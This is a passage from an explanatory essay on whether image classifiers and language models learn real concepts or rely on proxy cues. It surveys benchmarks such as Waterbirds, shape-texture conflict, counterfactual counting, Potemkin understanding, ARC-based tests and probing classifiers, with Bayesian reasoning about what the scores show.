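| Waterbird on water, "waterbird" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land, "waterbird" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Waterbird on land, "landbird" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1/19 |

By Bayes' rule, we multiply our previous odds of the category hypothesis over the background hypothesis by this ratio. A correct answer about a waterbird on water multiplies them by 1, so even a thousand such answers leave them unchanged. A correct answer about a waterbird on land multiplies them by 19, and three independent ones multiply them by 19³, or 6,859. Someone who initially thought the background hypothesis 100 times more likely should now think the category hypothesis about 69 times more likely.

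The answers have to be independent. Three photographs of the same gull in the same field provide little more evidence than one, because whatever helped the classifier with one probably helped with the others.

A wrong answer on a conflict case cancels a right one, so *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones give a ratio of 19^(*r*−*w*). Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 conflict cases right, about the same rate as the ResNet-50 in its worst group. The ratio is then 19²⁰, or roughly 4 × 10²⁵ to 1 in favour of the category hypothesis. But both hypotheses fit the results badly, since the category hypothesis predicted about 95 correct answers and the background hypothesis about 5. A third hypothesis, on which the classifier uses both the bird and the background and gets 60% of conflict cases right, fits better than the category hypothesis by about 10²⁴ to 1. So we need to look at the accuracy as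 well as the ratio.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* uses Waterbirds to illustrate a licensing scheme in which developers would have to give a regulator statistical evidence that their classifiers don't rely on the background. Under this scheme, a developer who submitted only pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would have provided no evidence.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

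Unlike the background, some cues are part of the animal itself. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and other researchers tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled in with elephant skin. People mostly identify such pictures by shape. Standard networks mostly used texture, and the researchers concluded that the networks were biased towards it.

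Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe how the test works. It has 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, made from 160 pictures that supplied the shapes and 48 that supplied the textures. If a network gives the category of the shape *n*ₛ times and the category of the texture *n*ₜ times, its *shape bias* is

*n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

Unlike Waterbirds, this experiment has no right answer. The Waterbirds image contains a real gull pasted onto a forest, but the image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin doesn't contain a real cat. Shape and texture are both proxy cues, and an answer is scored as correct if it follows the cue that people prefer. The image resembles Keil's raccoon that looks like a skunk, but it comes without a story about what the animal was before.

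Kim and colleagues also found several faults in how shape bias is measured. The measure ignores overall accuracy, so a network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. It also depends on which answers are permitted. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, identified on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when they could give any label they had been trained on, and 20% and 30% when they were limited to the test's own categories. For the same networks and pictures, these averages would give a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

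Many of the pictures are also hard for people. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify shapes and textures, and measured how well they agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. So some of the human preference for shape may just be because people couldn't tell what the texture was.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) goes further and rejects the original conclusion. It argues that the textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, which a network that answered "elephant" may have used. It also argues that people may have relied on shape because they had to answer by choosing an icon, which encourages matching by shape.

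Kim and colleagues replaced the mixed pictures with ones that show only a shape or only a texture. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified 46% of these shapes and 63% of these textures. The shapes came from categories such as clocks and the textures from categories such as strawberries, so we can't infer from the two figures which cue the networks would follow if shape and texture conflicted. The 46% does show that these networks can use shape.

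*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reports that standard image networks still classify mostly by texture when it conflicts with shape, while networks trained with language guidance rely markedly more on shape. Its test pictures also combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, so the same doubts may apply. It seems safe to say that the balance depends on training, but not that neural networks in general rely mainly on texture.

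### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Models that take in both pictures and text can answer questions about a picture as well as label it. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* to test models on pictures that contradict what is usually true. They added a fifth leg to a picture of a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked the model to count the legs or stripes.

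Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05% across seven kinds of picture, 6.13% for logos and 2.12% for animals' legs. Of all answers, 75.7% were the familiar ones, such as "four" for the number of legs on the dog. Asking the models to check their answers hardly helped. Removing the background raised the average to 38.14%, so the models relied partly on the scene.

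On its own, the models' 100% score on unaltered pictures is no evidence that they count, because a model that counts the legs and a model that recognises a dog and recalls that dogs have four legs will both answer "four".

Newer models' scores on the same test vary widely. The later scores in this table come from ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a page of results for the company's own models and some competitors. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* was published on 30 June 2026.

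| Model | Accuracy on altered pictures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | Vo and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | Vo and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6% | Vo and colleagues, 2025 |
| o3 | 18.5% | Vo and colleagues, 2025 |
| o4-mini | 20.3% | Vo and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | ByteDance, 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | ByteDance, 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | ByteDance, 2026 |
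| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | ByteDance, 2026 |

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 554 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got 47.5% on the altered ones, well below the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

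The familiar number made up 77% of the models' mistakes, whereas simple miscounting should have spread them over different numbers. The models gave the familiar number for about two thirds of the pictures with parts removed, but for between 22% and 36% of those with parts added.

These scores come from models answering without extended reasoning. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four of the open models, accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points. They didn't report the same comparison for Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which may gain more from reasoning.

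A model doesn't always give the familiar answer when a picture has been altered. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the original pictures and 15.1% of the altered ones. On industrial pictures, however, it did better with the altered ones (85.1%) than with the originals (72.6%).

In these experiments, the kind of animal is the proxy cue, and the category is something like "things with five legs". A model that answers "four" when shown a five-legged dog may still have the concept DOG. It has probably recognised the dog, and it connects dogs with having four legs, which Brandom would regard as part of understanding the word. But the mistake does show that we can't take a model's correct statements about ordinary pictures as evidence that it checked those details in the picture.

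### Cues that nobody thought of

A classifier that passes a cue-conflict test may still be using some other cue, just as the man who sorts silent dogs correctly may be going by their smell. In the calculation above, "follows the category" therefore covers any rule that gives the right answer when the background is misleading. If most of the waterbirds in the collection were pale and most of the landbirds dark, a classifier that went by plumage colour would also pass, and even odds of 6,859 to 1 against the background rule would not be evidence against the plumage rule. Ruling out the plumage rule would require testing the classifier on dark waterbirds and pale landbirds.

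Testing every suspected cue in this way still isn't enough if the classifier combines them, for instance by going with the majority of three cues such as the background, the plumage and the size of the bird.

| Test picture of a waterbird | Background | Plumage | Size | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background in conflict | Landbird | Waterbird | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Plumage in conflict | Waterbird | Landbird | Waterbird | Waterbird |
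| Size in conflict | Waterbird | Waterbird | Landbird | Waterbird |
| Any two in conflict | | | | Landbird |

This classifier passes all three separate tests using only the three cues. It fails only when two of the cues conflict with the category at once. Ten two-valued cues would give 1,024 combinations to test.

Relying on several fallible cues is not in itself a fault, and Millikan's account allows it. But the three tests can't distinguish this classifier, which uses three cues, from a birdwatcher who uses hundreds.

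A well-known test can also become less informative, because developers can train models on similar examples. Vo and colleagues' pictures have been public since 2025, and a model trained on pictures like them could learn a new shortcut, such as avoiding the usual number when an animal looks edited. Nothing suggests that this explains Seed2.0 Pro's 77.4%, but the score alone can't rule it out. Pairs of pictures like those in CounterCount would catch a model that always avoided the usual number, because it would fail on the ordinary pictures, but they would miss one that had learned to detect traces of editing, since only one picture in each pair has them. To catch that second model, researchers would need altered pictures made in a different way, or photographs of real animals with unusual numbers of legs.

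### What a fair comparison with people requires

People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues note that we recognise objects faster where we expect to see them. Nobody has much practice with five-legged dogs or cats with elephant skin, so one might object that these experiments hold classifiers to a standard that people don't meet either.

People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on Vo and colleagues' test, although they counted animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. The study gives separate scores for people and models on the same pictures, which is the minimum for a comparison. Both should also be able to recognise the pictures, and evidently they couldn't both recognise the texture pictures.

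CounterCount meets these conditions fairly well. People saw each picture for a few seconds and answered the same multiple-choice questions as the models, scoring 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. But each human answer was the majority choice of 25 people, while each model answered alone. If every person had an independent 70% chance of being right, at least 13 of the 25 would be right about 98% of the time. Individuals probably did much better than 70%, given how well people counted legs in the study by Vo and colleagues, but 97.5% is not the score of a typical person.

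People also know from the word "waterbird" that the question is about a bird, whereas the ResNet-50 had only labelled pictures. If we showed people the Waterbirds training set with the labels "A" and "B", some would probably decide that A meant water. It would be fairer to compare people with a model that also has the words. CLIP and SigLIP 2 can match pictures to descriptions of the two kinds of bird without training on the Waterbirds pictures, and Zaazou and Thomas report worst-group accuracies of 51.3% and 50.9% for them on this task. Guessing would give 50%, so having the words evidently didn't help these two networks much with the hardest group.

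Researchers can also explain the task to newer models. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives Qwen3-VL-Thinking the Waterbirds pictures with an instruction to ignore the background. Alzahrani and colleagues warned both people and models that some pictures might be altered and told them to count only what they saw. People's accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 97.5% to 97.8%, and the models' average rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. So most of the gap isn't due to the models not knowing that pictures might be altered.

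A fair comparison also has to allow for reasonable mistakes. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of birds have been on their usual background. A forest behind a bird then favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If a blurred view of the bird favours "waterbird" by 3 to 1, and the two clues are independent, the best answer is "landbird", by about 6 to 1, although it will be wrong if the bird is a gull. If a sharper view of the bird against the same forest favours "waterbird" by 1,000 to 1, the best answer is "waterbird", by about 53 to 1.

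The farmer does roughly this when she relies on the grass without her glasses but on the animal's own appearance when she has them on. Researchers could test whether a classifier does too by showing it the same conflict cases at several levels of blur. If it uses the background as evidence about the bird, the background should affect its labels less as the bird becomes clearer. If it labels the gull a landbird even in the sharpest picture, it gives the forest more weight than the evidence justifies.

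## Tests of what else a model can do with a category

A trainee who says "cow" whenever he sees grass could memorise a dictionary entry for "cow" in a language he doesn't speak. He would then give a perfect definition and still label 95% of the photographs correctly, but if asked to draw a cow, he would draw grass. Researchers have run similar tests on neural networks. Besides labels, they have asked for definitions, new examples and corrections to faulty examples, or they have examined how a network produces its label.

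### Four tests drawn from Fodor

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned part of Fodor's theory into tests that a program can run. Fodor set five conditions in 1998: concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they are parts of thoughts and of one another, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, since hardly anybody doubts that networks learn, and made four tests from the rest.

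The networks had to label simple drawings with invented words. Each drawing had one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two kinds of edge (clean or fuzzy), which gives 18 classes. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Unlike a cow, a dax has a definition, so the researchers knew exactly which features make something a dax.

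| Requirement | What the network had to do | Result for five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change its label when a defining feature of the drawing changes | Met, with about 98% of labels correct |
| Types | Represent "vertical" the same way whatever shape and edge go with it | Mostly met |
| Modularity | Keep "oval" when researchers delete "vertical" from its internal activity | Mostly met |
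| Causality | Stop telling layouts apart once researchers have deleted the layout | Failed by all five |

For types and modularity, Lovering and Pavlick trained a simple detector to read the features off the network's activity, so these tests show that the information is decodable. In the causality test, they deleted the layout information to see whether the system relied on it. The detector could no longer find the layout, but the system could still tell a dax from a "slup", which differs only in layout, far better than chance, so its labels must have depended on something the detector had missed.

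Perhaps the network represents "horizontal ovals" as a single unit and also has separate representations of "horizontal" and "oval" that it doesn't use. Or the deletion may have been incomplete, since it removed only the most prominent pattern that separated the layouts. When the researchers removed more, every feature was impaired. Lovering and Pavlick leave the question open and expect that better tools could change the result. They also regard passing all four tests as necessary but not sufficient for having a concept in Fodor's sense.

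The grounding result depended on the training pictures. When each class had its own colour in 99% of them, the networks pretrained on large collections of photographs got about 75% right on drawings where colour no longer indicated the class, compared with 5.6% by chance.

People did worse than the networks on the ordinary drawings. When 150 people saw three examples of each class and then labelled new drawings, the majority answer was right 63% of the time, partly because fuzzy edges were hard to see. This result doesn't show that they lack the concept of a fuzzy edge.

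### Defining a rhyme scheme and writing one

Teachers often accept a good definition of a haiku as evidence that a student understands haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a short exam can catch most misunderstandings. For example, a student who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define haikus wrongly and make the same mistake each time they write one.

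They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A language model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It could then give the correct answer to every question on an exam and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*. They conclude that an exam made for people is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

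An exam can work even on a model whose misunderstandings are unlike any human's, as long as each one produces a wrong answer somewhere in *S*. But we can't assume that they all do just because the exam works on people, and this is enough to cast doubt on many benchmark scores.

To see how often models fall short in this way, the researchers asked seven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still got 40% of the tasks wrong when asked to produce an example, and 40% when asked to edit one. They also got about 27.5% of judgements wrong when asked whether something was an example, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing.

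GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, supplied a line that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it didn't. To measure such inconsistency, the researchers had models produce an example and then judge it in a separate conversation. On a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (random), GPT-4o scored 0.64, while two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Though consistent, DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks on concepts it had defined correctly.

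*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a correct definition isn't proof of understanding in people either, because students pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems without understanding much. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they counted a concept as understood only if the model had also classified several examples correctly, its performance on further questions was only modestly better.

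A bigger weakness is that the paper gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, rather than people's scores on the same tasks. Some of the tasks look hard even for people who understand the concept. The examples of psychological biases were Reddit posts labelled by behavioural scientists, and two people who can both define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree about whether an angry post about a boyfriend contains it. Writing to a constraint also takes skill, and plenty of people who know what a sonnet is couldn't write one.

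One can also test directly whether models misunderstand things as people do. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used a task in which people work out from examples what a made-up adjective means, so that "wudsy" might mean "blue or small, but not both". Language models fitted people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models, which had logical operators built in. So a model may learn some concepts in a fairly human way and get others wrong in ways no person would, and an exam could be valid only for the first kind.

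Even a model that can define a term well may be poor at judging other definitions of it. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models know the field's terms well and notice when one is used in the wrong context, but they have trouble spotting incomplete definitions and sometimes reject correct ones.

### Right answers from unintended rules

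Abstract puzzles avoid some of these problems, because a solver can't have memorised the definition of a rule that is new to it. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of 480 easier test grids built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 25% on ConceptARC.

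Two years later, the best models were doing about as well as people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three of them to state the rule as well as produce the grid, then compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. An "unintended" rule fits all the examples but misses the idea behind them, and a "wrong" rule doesn't fit the examples.

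| Solver | Correct grids | Of these, unintended rule | Of these, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's. Nearly a fifth of the people's rules were too unclear to classify, and leaving those out raises their figure to about 9%. The people saw pictures, while the models saw grids of digits in which each digit stood for a colour.

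Some of the unintended rules are pure proxy cues. In one puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Shapes with others on top of them tend to fill less of the rectangle around them, and the rule would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle. It would fail on a grid with a solid square at the bottom and a thin cross on top.

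Other rules used the digits as numbers, for example by recolouring cells to match the largest one. The numerical order of the digits means nothing in these puzzles, but the rules happened to fit the examples. In a small follow-up, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" in the original ARC puzzles, and GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65%. The model may have been relying on the numbers, or rows of symbols may be harder for it to process.

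A model could also solve a puzzle using one rule and describe a different one. Beger and colleagues found that the grid a model produced matched the rule it stated in over 90% of cases. A match is better evidence that the model used its stated rule when that rule is strange than when it is correct, because a correct grid will match the correct rule however the model arrived at it.

When the models got the puzzles as images, their scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often misjudged the size of the grid or put something slightly out of place.

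### Five uses of one rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combined the puzzles with the Potemkin test and tried them on models from 2026. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a spoiled one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The researchers used 400 public puzzles and 50 new ones of their own.

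| Model | Public puzzles: usual test | Public: all five uses | New puzzles: usual test | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Some of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that passed each use 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when asked for five different uses once each, and in 20.2% when asked for a single use five times. Varying the use did find more failures, but most of them look like ordinary unreliability that repeating the same kind of question would also have exposed.

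The study's counts also show how often a model failed after writing a program that solved the puzzle's own examples. This failure rate is the closest match to the 2025 figures.

| Wrong after a correct definition | Judging an example | Producing one | Another use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 concepts, models up to early 2025 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% (editing) |
| Public puzzles, 2026 models | 7% | 16% | 10% (working backwards) |
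| New puzzles, 2026 models | 19% | 40% | 30% (working backwards) |

The first two rows can't be compared to measure progress because their tasks are too different. The difference between the last two rows could mean that the new puzzles are harder, or that the models had practised on the public ones. At least one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly trained on the public puzzles.

The percentages also don't show what the best models can do now. The researchers mostly used low-effort settings. Claude's score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when they removed its reasoning allowance, so a larger allowance might well have raised it. Stronger models have come out since.

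Researchers can also test how reliably a model applies a category within a single use. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to eight open-weight models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%.

If the model either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it, and made no other errors, the last two figures would both be 63%. If it had the same 63% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles. The actual result is somewhere between these. Because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, it's hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from a partial grasp of the rule and how much from copying errors.

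A model can apply a rule reliably without being able to do much else with it, though. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a tiny network only on these puzzles. Given 24 examples of each puzzle, it got all ten test grids right in 58% of the puzzles, far more than any of the large models, which saw three examples of each. The network can't define a rule or use it for anything except completing the grids.

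### What a single score leaves open

Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is named for. We would naturally call the thousand photographs of cows and camels a test of "recognising cows", but a classifier can score 95% on it by recognising grass. ConceptARC's "top and bottom" puzzles are meant to test whether a model grasps what is on top of what, but a model can solve some of them by measuring how sparse a shape looks.

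A test can also measure abilities other than having the concept. o3's score on images depended partly on how well it could read the size of a grid, and the people who mislabelled the dax-like drawings misperceived the drawings rather than misunderstood the category. The tests in this section have the same problem. Writing a good sonnet takes skill at rhyming as well as knowledge of what a sonnet is, so a bad sonnet is only weak evidence that its writer lacks that knowledge, though a good one is strong evidence of having it.

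*Underspecification* is a separate problem. Training data and a test set usually leave many different rules in the running, all with nearly the same score, and which of them a network ends up with can depend on accidents such as its random starting weights. Suppose two rules *f* and *g* give different answers only on a set of pictures *D*. If *P*(*D*) is the share of such pictures in a test, then

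|accuracy of *f* − accuracy of *g*| ≤ *P*(*D*).

Suppose rule *f* classifies photographs by the animal and never makes a mistake, while rule *g* classifies them by the grass. The two rules disagree on 5% of the original thousand photographs (*P*(*D*) = 5%), so their accuracy on that test could differ by at most five percentage points. Adding more photographs in the same proportions would not raise that limit. With the proportions reversed, *P*(*D*) is 95%, and the two rules are easy to tell apart.

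Real models also differ in this way, and their scores on the usual test don't show it. In *PotARCin*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are 1.5 points apart on the usual test with public puzzles but 20.6 points apart on all five uses. Kimi K2.5 is last on the usual test but slightly ahead of Claude on all five.

The puzzles are also underspecified, since more than one rule can fit three examples. When researchers mark a model wrong for accepting a pair of grids, it may be applying a different rule that fits the examples just as well. This is a fault in the test, but anyone who learns from examples faces the same problem, including Dretske's pupil and his fox.

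A better-designed test can help with both problems, but it can't narrow the remaining rules to one, because any finite list of questions leaves some cases out.

### Could many proxies add up to a concept?

A model that passes tests of several uses of a category is less likely to be relying on a single proxy cue, but it could have a different trick for each use. It might define sonnets by repeating a common sentence, recognise them by their length and old-fashioned words, and write them by imitating famous ones. It would then resemble the classifier that took a majority vote of background, plumage and size. The model would fail each new kind of question only until it learned a trick for that kind too.

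Some evidence for such a collection comes from the rules that models stated for ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues kept finding the same devices in them, such as drawing a rectangle around a shape or tracing a path from cell to neighbouring cell. The models used these devices for many kinds of puzzle, in place of ideas like "object" or "inside". But a device that works across many puzzles isn't quite a proxy for any one idea. At least on a grid, checking whether a path can be traced from a cell to the edge is a perfectly good way to tell whether the cell is inside something.

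Other evidence suggests that a model's answers draw on something more unified. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions and asked for the word each one described. After 24 examples with other words, LLaMA3-70B was right 89% of the time. The researchers then measured how similar the model's internal representations of different things were to one another. This pattern of similarities stayed much the same whichever examples they used. Models whose pattern was closer to LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do better on a range of other language and reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.83).

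A single store of knowledge that served many uses would explain this correlation, but it may be that larger models have both a more typical pattern and better scores. The *PotARCin* results are ambiguous in a similar way. Models passed all five uses of a rule more often than they would have if success in each were independent. A shared grasp of the rule would explain this, but so would some puzzles being easier than others.

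A more direct test would change one fact about a category and check whether the model applies the change across different tasks. For example, a tester could tell a model that in a certain poetry club the closing couplet of a sonnet comes first. If the model draws on the same knowledge of sonnets for every task, it should now define, recognise, write and fix the club's sonnets accordingly, whereas a model with a separate method for each task would need to be told four times. Current language models may well pass this particular test, so a serious version would use corrections whose consequences take some working out, and would look for their effects in tasks that nobody had mentioned.

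*The Counterexample Game* (2026) describes a related exercise. One model gets a definition of something like lying and has to invent a realistic case that the definition gets wrong. A model then has to revise the definition without merely listing the case as an exception. The trainee who says "cow" on seeing grass "unless somebody mentions a hump" has merely listed an exception.

If a model passed all these tests but turned out to have used only proxy cues, thousands of them, it isn't clear that it would lack the concept. The farmer recognises cows by proxy cues too, and on Millikan's account she can still have the concept if what she learns through one cue is available through all the others. On Fodor's theory, the model is thinking about cows if it would drop any cue that it found no longer went with cows. But a model whose cues are unconnected still differs from the farmer, however many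 cues it has, because it can learn that an animal is sick when it recognises it by one cue and not know this when it recognises the same animal by another.

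## Inspecting the inside of a classifier

Whether a model's cues are connected depends on what happens between its input and its output. Engineers can record everything a network computes while it processes a picture, which nobody can do with a human brain. But the record for one picture may contain thousands of numbers, with no labels to show what they represent. Researchers therefore often train a second, much simpler program to interpret them.

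### Reading a property with a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents horns. They run labelled photographs through it without changing its weights, and record the activity **h** at one layer for each photograph. Then they train the probe to predict from **h** whether the animal has horns. A linear probe multiplies each number in **h** by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and answers "horns" if

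**w** · **h** + *b* > 0.

If the probe does well on new photographs, information about horns is decodable from that layer. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could learn to detect horns itself, even from the photograph's pixels, which also contain that information.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on seven open language models. For ambition, they had another language model write thousands of pairs of short texts with similar sentence structure, one involving ambition and one not. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah only needs her followers to see something. A probe on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B classified the texts correctly 91% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. When they cut the probe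 from 4,096 weights to 80, accuracy was still 80%. They also wrote 50 stories in which only two of 32 sentences involved ambition. On average, the probe's output was above its threshold in those two sentences and below it elsewhere.

But a probe could get 87% right from the average of the words' initial representations, before the model had processed them in context. An average contains no information about word order, so much of the accuracy could come from telltale words such as "aim". Abdelwahab and colleagues reply that running averages failed on the longer stories, so the model must be doing more than collecting words. However, the averages could also have failed because a few telltale words were diluted among hundreds of others. They acknowledge that their texts may contain subtle patterns that give away the labels, and they leave to later work the question of whether what the probes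 detect affects what the models write.

### When the probe relies on a proxy cue

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut like any other. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the network represents the right property perfectly and no shortcut is needed.

One of their tasks was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the standard data for this task, contradictions often contain negation words such as "never". Suppose a network represents each pair of sentences by just two numbers, one for negation and one for contradiction, with these invented values:

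| Pair of sentences | Negation | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, contradiction | 1 | 1 |
| Negation, no contradiction | 3 | −1 |
| No negation, no contradiction | −1 | −1 |
| No negation, contradiction | −3 | 1 |

A probe for negation could classify every example correctly using only the first number. But standard training also tends to produce a large *margin*, which is the distance from the probe's dividing line to the nearest example. Using only the first number gives a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies every example correctly, and its margin is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training would therefore tend to produce the second probe, which gives contradiction as much weight as negation.

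A probe can therefore seem to find a property that the network doesn't represent. Let κ be the share of examples in which negation and contradiction are both present or both absent. If a network represents contradiction perfectly and negation not at all, a probe for negation can still reach an accuracy of κ by using contradiction instead. Its accuracy would be 50% when the two labels are unrelated, 80% when κ is 0.8, and 100% when the labels always agree.

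Kumar and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained networks to do the main task while making a probe for negation fail. They varied κ from 0.5 to 1, and the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that rose with κ, rather than at 50%. One would expect this even if the training had removed negation completely. The networks' errors on the less common combinations showed that it hadn't, but nobody could have learned this from the probe's score.

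They also examined classifiers that couldn't have relied on negation, because none of their training sentences contained negation words. Amnesic probing tests for reliance much as Lovering and Pavlick did, by repeatedly deleting whatever a probe for the property used. If the network then gets worse at its main task, its users conclude that the network relied on the property. The accuracy of these classifiers should therefore have held up. Instead, it fell to chance for every κ above 0.5, because the probes had partly used contradiction and the deletions removed that too. Results were similar for tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property.

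One remedy is to train the probe on data in which the two labels are unrelated. Like the cue-conflict experiments, this deals only with cues somebody has thought of.

### A microscope lens the network had never seen

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a network that labels photographs of skin cancer. They inserted an artificial microscope lens into some of the pictures they used to inspect the network, mostly those of melanoma, and made nine sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. None of the training pictures showed this lens, so the network could not have learned to associate it with melanoma, and the lens should have had no importance in the network's last two layers. But as the correlation rose, the linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for all the properties tested.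 The probe could predict the lens because the network's activity reflected melanoma, which was correlated with the lens in these pictures.

Their own method, ICON, analyses all the listed properties together to estimate how much of the variation in a layer's activity each one explains. If the activity matched people's sex exactly, and income had a correlation of 0.5 with sex, income alone would seem to explain 0.5², or 25%, of the variation, but it would explain nothing once sex was accounted for. By this measure, the lens explained less than 1% of the variation in all nine sets. In networks that had learned to use the lens as a shortcut, it explained up to 43% of the variation in the final output.

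When two properties explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. This prevents many false alarms, but if a network used both sex and income, ICON could understate the influence of the weaker one. It also can't identify a property that isn't on the researchers' list, though it measures how much variation the list leaves unexplained.

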